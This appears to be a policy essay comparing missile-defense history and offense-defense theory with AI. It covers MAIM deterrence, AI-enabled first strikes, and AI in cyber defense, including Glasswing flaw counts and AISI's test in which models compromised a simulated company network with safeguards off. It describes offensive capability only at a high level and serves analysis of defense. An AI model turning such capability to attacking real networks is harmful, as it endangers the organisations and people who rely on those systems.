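In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several critics, including Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, who argue that sabotage may not be much of a deterrent because a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Suppose a project costs 5, would be worth 100 if it succeeded, and has a 90 percent chance of being sabotaged. The expected gain is still 5 (0.1 × 100 − 5), so an ambitious government might as well try. Nuclear retaliation deters much more strongly because the attacker could lose far more than the cost of the attack.

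Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even if the rival continues. The rival would have to protect itself with money it could otherwise spend on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Other governments could then escalate further. This reply partly concedes Rehman's point, since it relies on delay and on the risk of a wider conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt, however, that any state would persist against such a response.

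Other critics question the timing. David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to notice and act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years, and that inspections could support earlier limits. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, because the two are probably only months apart. A recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, but the same speed would leave rivals less time for sabotage.

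Critics also fear that a government might attack because of bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, and that agreed limits would reduce it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also think that both a race and a system of threats raise the risk of escalation. They accept that threats could give people more time to make AI safer. But they worry that there may always be someone who doesn't know where the limits are, and they expect the system to be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving. Hendrycks and Khoja also intend it to last only some years, until governments can verify one another's projects.

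MAIM is less stable than nuclear deterrence. A country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can wait, because it can still retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the loser of an AI race could not retaliate, so waiting could be fatal. Governments would have to act early, on uncertain evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on acting first, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. That comparison is discouraging, because Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, in a war in which Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel. China could respond to an attack on its data centers with nuclear weapons.

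### How plausible is an AI-built first-strike capability?

Retaliatory forces were more vulnerable than many people assumed. According to pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, a new type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time. It did this without modern AI, so better sensors and analysis might make it possible again. But the United States had no missile defense to stop the Soviet missiles that survived such an attack.

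Cost is still a serious obstacle to building a large constellation of space-based interceptors. At the $22 million apiece that CBO assumed, 100,000 interceptors would cost $2.2 trillion. If they lasted five years, replacing them would cost another $440 billion a year. The American Physical Society's estimates for North Korea imply that a constellation of this size could engage roughly 60 fast-burning or 250 slow-burning missiles launched together. That might be enough for a country that struck first to handle the missiles its enemy had left, but only if it could afford the constellation. In the blog post's scenario, AI reduces costs by orders of magnitude. A hundredfold reduction would cut the replacement cost to about $4.4 billion a year, which a superpower could easily afford.

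Nobody has shown that AI can make interceptors that cheap. AI can speed up design and software, but engineers still have to build factories, launch satellites and test weapons. Even according to the blog post, progress would eventually depend on how fast people could run experiments. The post estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare the attack.

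Some parts of the defender's arsenal change even more slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of Columbia-class submarines. The United States began building the first one in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI revealed a way to find these submarines, the Navy could not replace them quickly.

Other responses would be faster and cheaper. A worried government could send more submarines to sea, move its launchers out of their garrisons, or add decoys. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures. Bombers and cruise missiles would also get around a shield designed for ballistic missiles.

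The attacker would need every step to work on the first attempt. Suppose it had a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each of three steps: finding every submarine, destroying almost everything else before launch, and intercepting the rest. If these chances were independent, the plan would have about a 73 percent chance of succeeding (0.9^3) and a 27 percent chance of failing, in which case the attacker could lose some of its cities.

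AI is therefore unlikely to give any country a reliable way to escape retaliation in the next few years, though a large and lasting lead in AI could change that in the 2030s. AI could threaten parts of a country's ability to retaliate sooner. Finding launchers in satellite images mostly requires searching through data, and AI could also help hackers interfere with the networks that carry launch orders. An effective missile shield would also require factories and rockets.

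Rendall and colleagues argue that fears of a first strike, even if unfounded, might make governments quicker to fire in a crisis. They note that weaker states might be tempted to let machines decide when to launch, and that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could disagree about which of them was ahead.

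### Why calling it defensive would not help

A government that built such a system would probably call it defensive, as Reagan did with SDI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Reagan's experience supports them, since Gorbachev still wanted limits on testing after Reagan offered to give up ballistic missiles and share the shield.

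AI would make such a promise even harder to believe. An interceptor can't sink a submarine, but an AI system that designs interceptors might also help design missiles or find submarines. Sharing the system would be technically easy, since software can be copied in minutes. But the copy would also give a rival these offensive uses, and the developer could keep its next, better version secret.

Gorbachev's proposed limit on missile defense would not work for AI. He would allow research only in the laboratory, because a shield could not threaten anyone until the Americans tested it outside. With AI, the most alarming step could take place entirely inside a data center, so rivals would have to inspect the computers themselves, which is much more intrusive than watching for tests in space.

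They could still watch for the interceptors, because a country would find it hard to hide tens of thousands of satellites, though it might lie about their purpose. The blog post suggests that an attacker could disguise orbiting nuclear weapons as a space data center. Limits on satellites and interceptors would therefore need inspections before launch, but the limits would at least restrict hardware that a new government could not build quickly.

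## Which features of missile defense carry over to AI defenses?

People call vaccines, security software and missile shields defensive, so we can't tell from the label which of them would alarm a rival or fail under attack. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's special adviser on arms control, supplied more specific tests for the administration's own missile shield.

### Nitze's criteria

Nitze set out his tests on February 20, 1985, in a speech to the World Affairs Council in Philadelphia. A defense had to be effective, meaning that it worked. It had to be survivable, so that an enemy could not begin an attack by destroying it. It also had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding to the defense had to cost less than adding enough missiles to overcome it (a cost-exchange ratio below one). Nitze said that if the technologies in SDI fell short, "we are not about to deploy them", according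 to Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010).

The State Department gave its reasons for the last two tests that June, in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). The survivability test was meant to preserve crisis stability, since an enemy would have a reason to strike early at a defense it could easily destroy. The cost test was meant to discourage an arms race. If each new missile cost more than the defense needed to stop it, the Soviets would gain little by building more. They were already threatening to do so. A week after the speech, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam noted their argument that SDI would force them to build up their missiles, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

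Some supporters of SDI thought Nitze was trying to stop it. Daniel Graham, a retired general who led a group that lobbied for missile defense, said the criteria "were put in to kill" the program's prospects. General William Burns, who had negotiated alongside Nitze, answered that they would kill only early deployment of a system nobody knew would work. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, records both views. Krepon, whose account is closer to Graham's, thinks Nitze wanted to put deep cuts in nuclear weapons ahead of missile defense, and chose criteria that the most ambitious shields could not meet but that their supporters could not decently oppose. Krepon still calls the criteria common sense.

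A cost test is reliable only if its estimates are. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that most Soviet countermeasures would cost more, and probably work less well, than SDI's critics alleged. A Soviet source had claimed that a highly efficient set of countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 percent as much as the shield. Nobody could settle the question, because neither the shield nor most of the countermeasures existed.

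Nitze's criteria also leave out the main danger of a successful shield. A shield could be effective, hard to destroy and cheap, and still tempt its owner to strike first and intercept whatever missiles the enemy had left. The State Department report described American defenses as ones that "threaten no one", but warned that Soviet defenses could blunt American retaliation, especially after a Soviet first strike. Nitze hoped to deal with this danger through diplomacy, with both countries introducing defenses together over what might be decades.

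### Jervis's two variables

The political scientist Robert Jervis had addressed that danger in 1978 in his work on the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, even if neither wants a war. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether other countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

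| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot tell the weapons apart | Most dangerous: even peaceful countries arm for attack and may gain by striking first | Milder: each side alarms the other, but a small response restores its safety |
| Others can tell the weapons apart | Aggression is possible, but the attacker's buildup gives warning | Safest: countries can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

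Few weapons are purely defensive, because even a weapon that cannot attack by itself can protect forces that do. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover the battlefield.

Nuclear deterrence partly reverses the usual categories of offensive and defensive weapons. In the 1970s, submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, but they could reliably hit cities in retaliation. They therefore protected their owner without threatening the other side's ability to retaliate. A shield over cities did threaten that ability, so in Jervis's scheme it counts as an offensive weapon. Jervis also compared nuclear deterrence to a world in which defenders have the advantage, because a country could protect its ability to retaliate for much less than a rival would have to spend to take it away.

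### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Jervis takes the advantage of offense or defense as given in his table. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how it changes when both sides spend more in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). This helps in thinking about AI, which may increase the number of drones or software flaws available to both attackers and defenders.

They write the attacker's expected success as F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. They then measure the balance in two ways. One is how well the attacker does when the two investments stay in a fixed proportion, for example when they are equal. The other compares the defender's investment with the smallest one that would give the attacker a chosen level of success, S*:

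R(D) = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

A larger R means an easier attack, so it is the reverse of the more common ratio, in which 3:1 favors the defender. Under the simplest definition of the balance, an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense would need exactly $6 million to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead let R depend on D.

Suppose a border has ten places where an invader could cross, each with room for one division per side. To break through at a crossing, an attacking force must be more than twice as large as the defending force there. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each country has two divisions, the defender has a fifth of a division at every crossing. The attacker sends a full division to each of two crossings, loses two-fifths of a division at each, and gets 1.2 divisions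 through. If each country has five divisions, the defender has half a division at every crossing, and the attacker cannot break through because a full division is only twice that size.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. As both sides' resources grow, the attacker is first better able to exploit gaps in the defense, and then the defender becomes able to fill them. They cite France's Maginot Line as a historical example. It did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany went around it in 1940. They think the defense might have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

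Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program contains ten flaws, the number Garfinkel and Dafoe use in their own example. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability e, independently of each other, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is e(1 − e). The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is therefore

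1 − (1 − e(1 − e))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (e) | Average number of usable flaws | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least one if the defender does not look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 61% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 94% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 61% | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9% | nearly 100% |

When each side finds one flaw in ten, the defender's search barely matters because the two sides rarely find the same flaw. The security researcher Eric Rescorla used similar reasoning to argue that defenders gain little by looking for flaws. As tools improve, the attacker does better until both sides find half of the flaws. The attacker's chance of success then falls, returning to its starting level when both sides find nine in ten and dropping quickly after that.

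The result is different if the defender has a head start. If the defender goes from finding 10 percent of the flaws to 50 percent while the attacker stays at 10 percent, the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw falls from 61 percent to 40 percent. If both reach 50 percent, it rises to 94 percent. This is a good argument for giving defenders new tools early, provided they fix what they find before attackers get the same tools.

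The result also depends on how many flaws the program has. If it had 100 flaws instead of ten and each side found 99 percent of them, the attacker would still have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that the defender had missed. That chance would fall below 10 percent only if each side found about 99.9 percent. The simple model also leaves out the flaws that new code adds. Attackers and defenders with similar AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-term effect of automated searching is ambiguous. In the long run, they expect defenders to win decisively if their tools can find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

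### Why missiles may differ from drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling:

- A point that the defender covers fully is safe.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find and exploit a gap.
- The attack achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

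They doubt that missile defense can meet the second condition. Their example is a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Suppose the attacker launches A missiles and the defender divides D interceptors evenly among them. If each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its target, and each surviving missile has a chance Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

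If P is 50 percent, Q is 100 percent and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, ten missiles produce 2.5 hits on average and 100 missiles produce 25. Ten times as much spending on both sides therefore means ten times as many hits. To prevent this increase, the ship would need enough interceptors to block every path a missile could take. But the interceptors would get in one another's way or destroy one another, and no ship could carry enough of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growth in spending on both sides to keep helping the attacker.

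The argument does not prove that homeland defense scales badly, because defending a country differs from defending a ship and the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The formula also keeps the ratio of interceptors to missiles fixed, whereas a rich defender could outspend a poor attacker. Still, the physics of strategic defense gives little reason to expect better scaling, because an orbital shield has to grow in proportion to the salvo it faces.

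Drones may be different, because a defending swarm could hover around a target, coordinate, and use the same drone against several attackers in turn. This makes it easier to imagine defenders filling the surrounding air. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider that outcome "plausible but far from certain", and it matters less if guns become the main defense against swarms. Even if defenders could eventually fill the air, larger swarms would help attackers first.

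### Is extra defense cheaper than extra attack?

The history of missile defense suggests five questions to ask about any proposed defense. The first is whether it passes Nitze's cost test. McNamara's analysts thought missile defense would fail, and the Congressional Budget Office's figures for Golden Dome imply that it still fails.

Analysts should apply this test to an AI defense at several levels of spending, because the balance can change as both sides grow. They should also count the cost of installing and maintaining the defense. For example, a tool might find software flaws for a few dollars each, but the defense is still expensive if every repair requires shutting down a power plant.

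Having more capable AI than an attacker may not be enough for defense. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI system that is very good at predicting the behavior of proteins but may still not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker system. The leader's advantage may also shrink when performance in a field approaches a ceiling, since followers can catch up but the leader can't improve much further. Safety then depends on whether the capability favors attack or defense.

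### Does it threaten a rival's ability to retaliate?

Nitze's criteria do not cover how a defense affects a rival's ability to retaliate, but that effect explains much of the trouble with missile defense. Even a weak defense can worry a rival that fears a first strike. Regional defenses against a small country's missiles have usually caused less alarm.

The same distinction is useful for AI. A defense against criminals or terrorists need not weaken any government's deterrent, but AI that found submarines or protected cities from nuclear missiles would. Cases in between are harder. For example, if a system secured military networks so well that a rival could no longer use a cyberweapon it was counting on, the rival would lose leverage but could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

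The SM-3 interceptor was meant for regional defense, but it later stopped an ICBM-type target. Someone judging an AI defense should therefore consider both what it can do today and what a later version might do, and ask whether a rival could see the change coming.

### Can the same tool attack?

Missile defense offers only limited guidance on technology that can be used for both attack and defense, because an interceptor is of little use for destroying a city. Some of the related technology was less specialized; the MIRV, for instance, grew out of a method of launching satellites.

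Technology that can serve both defense and attack is much more common in AI than in missile defense. A tool that finds software flaws can help whoever runs it, so work on defense may also make attacks easier. In Jervis's terms, other countries cannot tell whether such a tool is defensive or offensive, because they cannot know whether the government training it intends to fix the flaws it finds.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, describe advanced AI as generally neutral between offense and defense. For example, an algorithm that recognizes patterns can spot an intruder on a network or help the intruder avoid notice. But in practice they expect attackers to have an advantage in many areas, because exploiting one weakness usually takes less coordination than protecting everything.

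They identify six factors that affect which use spreads: what the system can do, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how its developer releases it, what safeguards it has, and the social and legal setting. Their list comes from known examples rather than measurements, so it can't show how much each factor matters. But it suggests that the answer for a given tool can change. A company might offer a flaw-finding system only to hospitals and software developers, then release a version that anyone can download and alter, which would give far more attackers the same technology.

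Restricting access will leave out some defenders. It also gives the company power over who gets protection, which Buterin wants to avoid.

### Can it be tested against an adversary who adapts?

GMD's test record is weak evidence of how it would perform against an enemy who has studied it, because its testers mostly knew what to expect. Regional defenses have faced harsher tests in combat. Iran changed its tactics between its April and October 2024 attacks on Israel, and more of its missiles got through.

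In a useful test of an AI defense, skilled people paid to break it would know how it works and could change their methods after each failure. Testers can attack a copy of a program thousands of times for much less than a single GMD intercept test costs. But attackers can practice cheaply too, so a result may not stay valid for long.

AI security researchers already hold defenses to a demanding standard. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) reviews surveys of the field and finds that papers on attacks often outnumber papers on defenses. Researchers also tend to expect a defense to be more robust, realistic or general before they treat it as a strong contribution. GMD could have benefited from similar skepticism. The paper warns that this imbalance discourages people from working on defenses, and it calls for more realistic evaluation, not weaker standards.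 It adds that the bottleneck in many areas may be engineering, maintenance and adoption by organizations, which laboratory tests don't measure.

### Does partial success help?

The value of a leaky defense depends on how much harm each failure causes. Such a defense can be well worth having against conventional missiles or around a missile field, but it may do little for a city under nuclear attack.

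This also determines which column of the software table matters. The average number of usable flaws is the better guide when each flaw lets a thief steal a little more money, but the chance of having at least one matters more when a single flaw gives an attacker control of the whole system. If both sides find 90 percent of the flaws, the average number of usable flaws is only 0.9, but the attacker still has a 61 percent chance of getting in.

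Designers can sometimes limit the damage a single flaw can do. For example, separating a hospital's records from its life-support machines would make one flaw less likely to affect both. Missile defense planners had fewer ways to limit the damage from a failure, because they could not make a nuclear explosion over a city tolerable.

### Applying the questions to missile defense

The five questions give quite different answers for different kinds of missile defense.

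| Question | Shield for cities | Defense of missile silos | Regional defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is extra defense cheaper than extra attack? | No | Possibly, since only some silos need to survive | Often not, though what it protects may be worth far more |
| Does it threaten retaliation? | Yes, if it can grow | Much less | Usually not, unless its interceptors can stop ICBMs |
| Can the same tool attack? | Not directly, but it can support a first strike | Hardly | It can cover an advancing army |
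| Has it faced an adversary who adapts? | No | No | Yes, in war |
| Does partial success help? | Little against a large attack | Yes | Yes |

The answers should not simply be added up. A defense that costs too much but threatens nobody mostly wastes money. A defense that endangers a rival's ability to retaliate could help cause a nuclear war, even if it is cheap, well tested and useless for direct attack. A tool that can also be used to attack may still be worth building if its developers can get it to defenders first.

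### The limits of one case

The questions fit the missile record partly because they come from it, so the table is not an independent test of them. Safeguard, SDI and GMD are not independent cases either, because they involved the same government, many of the same ideas, and a single type of target. Missile defense was also a contest between a few governments that could watch and bargain with one another, whereas many of the people who might misuse AI are criminals or terrorists. A better defense is less likely to start an arms race with them, but governments also can't negotiate limits with them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the ABM Treaty.

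Garfinkel and Dafoe did not analyze attacks with pathogens, and they modeled each conflict as a single round, with no reinforcements or repeated salvos. They suspected that adding rounds would not change the basic pattern, but they had not studied this in depth.

Theorists also disagree about whether a shift toward defense always helps. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two countries choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defenders have a strong advantage and worst at some intermediate balance between offense and defense. If that is right, a partial shift toward defense could leave countries worse off when they start from a strong attacker's advantage. Nitze's long transition would have passed through such a period.

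Finally, people have often been wrong about whether a new technology would favor attackers or defenders, as most analysts were about machine guns and barbed wire before the First World War. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the effect of having more of an existing weapon is easier to predict than the effect of a new kind, because armies have to learn by trial and error how to use something new. They think AI's greatest effect may come from a new kind of weapon that nobody has foreseen. Anyone who uses the five questions should therefore expect to ask them again as the technology changes.

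## AI and the defense of computer systems

Computer security offers the best chance of a defense that avoids the problems of missile defense. AI is already changing both attack and defense there, so there is evidence from 2026 as well as theory. Buterin puts secure software among the defenses to build first, but "cyber defense" covers several activities, and the five questions have very different answers for each.

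### Four ways to protect a computer

Much security work consists of finding and fixing flaws, which are mistakes in a program that let an outsider do something the owner never intended. After someone finds a flaw, the software's maker writes a fix and users install it.

Engineers can also write software in which whole classes of flaw are impossible. Many serious flaws, for instance, come from programs touching memory that belongs to something else, and some programming languages don't let them do it. Formal verification goes further. Engineers write an exact specification of what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it for every possible input. Ordinary tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. In 2009, Australian researchers finished such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. They needed about 20 person-years to verify some 8,700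 lines of code, while a modern browser has tens of millions. The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly.

AI may make such proofs much less work to produce, but someone still has to state the right theorem. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that computer-checked proofs are "highly sensitive to how you've formulated the theorem statement", and that checking the formulation often takes human experts. Green was writing about AI-designed attacks on ciphers, but the same is true of software, where proving that a program meets the wrong specification gives no protection.

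Defenders can also watch for attackers who have already broken in. This resembles the decoy problem, because an intruder tries to look like an ordinary user. Suppose a network handles a million logins a day, ten of them by intruders, and a detector flags 99 percent of the intruders' logins but also one legitimate login in a thousand. Each day it would produce about 1,000 false alarms and ten real ones, so staff would have to check about a hundred alarms to find each login by an intruder.

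Organizations can limit the damage of a breach by keeping backups, separating their networks, and giving each account access only to what it needs. These measures can work even if nobody knows how the attacker got in.

| Question | Finding and fixing flaws | Verified software | Detecting intrusions | Limiting damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is extra defense cheaper than extra attack? | Often, if users install fixes quickly | Yes for the flaws it rules out, though the first proof is expensive | Uncertain, since people must check alarms | Often, since one backup helps after many kinds of attack |
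| Does it threaten retaliation? | Not nuclear retaliation | Not nuclear retaliation | Not nuclear retaliation | Not nuclear retaliation |
| Can the same tool attack? | Yes | Hardly | Hardly | No |
| Has it faced an adversary who adapts? | Yes, constantly | Less often, because it is rare | Yes, constantly | Yes |
| Does partial success help? | Yes, unless one flaw gives control of everything | Yes, for the parts it covers | Yes, if the alarm comes early | Yes |

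### Why a fix is unlike an interceptor

An interceptor can destroy only one warhead, but a software company can write a fix once and copy it to every user for almost nothing. In a hypothetical case, a fix that costs $50,000 to write and test and is installed on ten million computers costs half a cent per computer. The defender's cost does not rise with the number of attackers who try the same flaw.

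A fix also lasts once a computer's owner installs it, unless a programmer makes the same mistake again. Repairs can therefore reduce the number of flaws in a program, provided new code does not add flaws faster than old ones are fixed.

But attackers also benefit from easy copying. Someone with a working attack can use it against every computer that still has the flaw, and attackers can learn from a published fix that older versions have a flaw worth looking for. Easy copying therefore gives the advantage on each machine to whichever side reaches it first.

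### What early access has found

AI companies' early-access programs try to help defenders find flaws before attackers do. When Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on April 7, it said that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

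The figures below are for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, and show how much work remains after the search. They come from Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which restates Anthropic's results, and from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| The model flagged them in more than 1,000 projects | 23,019 |
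| Of these, estimated as high or critical severity | 6,202 |
| Outside security firms checked a sample | 1,752 |
| The firms confirmed that they were real | about 1,590 (90.6%) |
| Anthropic reported them to the maintainers of 281 projects | 1,596 |
| Confirmed fixed | 97 |

Only 97 of the reported flaws, or 6 percent, had a confirmed fix. The count came about six weeks after the launch, when many maintainers had had little time to respond. The Cloud Security Alliance also compares the 97 fixes with all 10,000 discoveries and gets less than 1 percent. That figure is too pessimistic because the 10,000 include flaws that companies found in their own products, and the count could miss fixes for those. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser.

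Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and fixing them. When it expanded Glasswing to about 150 more organizations, it promised to shift its support gradually toward repairs.

OpenAI's Daybreak program controls who can use the company's most capable models for security work. In September, the company planned to limit its Astra model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with strict safeguards and kept a more permissive version for approved security users, whose activity it monitors.

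### Repairs are slower than discoveries

Large software makers are repairing flaws at record speed. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that some were fixing hundreds in a single update. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in one month.

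However, a fix doesn't protect a system until someone installs it, and the old equipment in many hospitals and water systems is hard to update. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for British organizations' longstanding weaknesses, which AI can now uncover.

Defenders have less time to prepare because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up with leading closed models faster. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Open models are also much cheaper to run, and users can easily remove their safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

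Whether a head start of that length is enough depends on how fast people install fixes. If half of the computers still exposed receive a fix each month, 6 percent remain exposed after four months and less than 1 percent after seven. If a tenth receive it each month, 66 percent remain exposed after four months and 48 percent after seven. Browsers that update themselves may be fixed faster than in the first case, and power plants may be fixed more slowly than in the second. AISI also cautioned that its measurement was not a prediction of whether open models would match the more recent jumps in ability, so the lead could lengthen again.

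Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders for now. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported his argument that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an automated tool breaks the target's computers, but a hospital that lets AI change its systems without supervision might accidentally disable them.

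The early figures on attacks are mixed. In September and again in early November, officials had not seen attacks rise to match the surge in discovered flaws. On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers relied on publicly available hacking tools and cheap open models, but Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Ordinary maintenance might have stopped many of these attacks, which supports Chismon's concern about how slowly defenders act more than any claim that attackers have become unstoppable.

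### Flaws that governments keep

Some software flaws stay unfixed because a government wants to use them. US agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying and sabotage. The risk of keeping flaws secret became obvious in 2017, when hackers published an attack tool that the National Security Agency had kept secret for years. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying Windows flaw a month earlier, but WannaCry, a malicious program that used the tool, still hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

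AI should make it less attractive for governments to keep software flaws secret. Suppose a government keeps 20 flaws secret, and a rival has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. The rival will find about two. If better tools raise the chance to 90 percent, the rival will find about 18, and the government will have left its own people exposed for very little advantage. But a government that believes it is far ahead in AI may expect its secrets to last and keep more of them.

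### The simulated company network

On December 1, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. The institute built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard security practices. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no weakness planted for models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

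| Model | Runs in which it compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Progress since the spring has been rapid. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier test on a small, weakly defended network, and it succeeded in only three of ten attempts, according to AISI.

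The conditions favored the attacker. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as if they already had a foothold in the network. It had automated controls but no security staff watching it, and it was smaller than most company networks, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Because there were only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions could plausibly be as low as about 74 percent. Even so, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

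In AISI's test, careful design and expert review did not keep the models out, which is bad news for organizations that rely on prevention alone. The test did not show whether alert defenders would have caught the models. Its results leave defenders the most room to improve in detection and in limiting damage, which is a good case for spending more on both.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models, reports less lopsided results on real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges was 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On hard challenges, it was 17 percent for Sol and 39 percent for Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

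These tests are also far cheaper than GMD's. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy 12 times in four days at a median cost of $168 a run, though building the network cost much more. Defenders with access to such a model could attack a copy of their own network, repair it and try again the same week.

### Have outsiders tested the benefits?

Outsiders have done much more to test these models' ability to attack than to test their makers' claims that they help defenders. The security firms that checked Glasswing's discoveries confirmed that most were real flaws. Those checks do not show how many break-ins the repairs prevented, because attackers might never have found some of the flaws, or might have used other flaws instead.

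The security expert Bruce Schneier is more critical in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He welcomes the discoveries but finds it strange that almost none of the flaws had a fix. He rejects the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. But that reason does not apply to flaws that already have fixes, and publishing a comparison of Mythos with other models on those flaws would answer much of Schneier's complaint.

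To test the defensive benefit, AISI staff spent two weeks using several advanced models to look for mistakes in the settings of a test version of their own research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is better evidence than a company's count of its own successes, but AISI did not compare the results with those of a team working without the models. Its engineers are also unusually skilled, so a small hospital might get much less out of the same tools.

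Because Glasswing grew in stages, researchers could run a stronger test by comparing organizations that joined in April with similar ones that joined later. They could measure how long each took to fix serious flaws and count how often attackers got in. They would have to account for Anthropic having started with some of the world's most capable technology companies.

### A discovery that is both warning and weapon

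Encryption methods depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses the method, and a small correction to the code won't remove it, so everyone has to switch to a different method.

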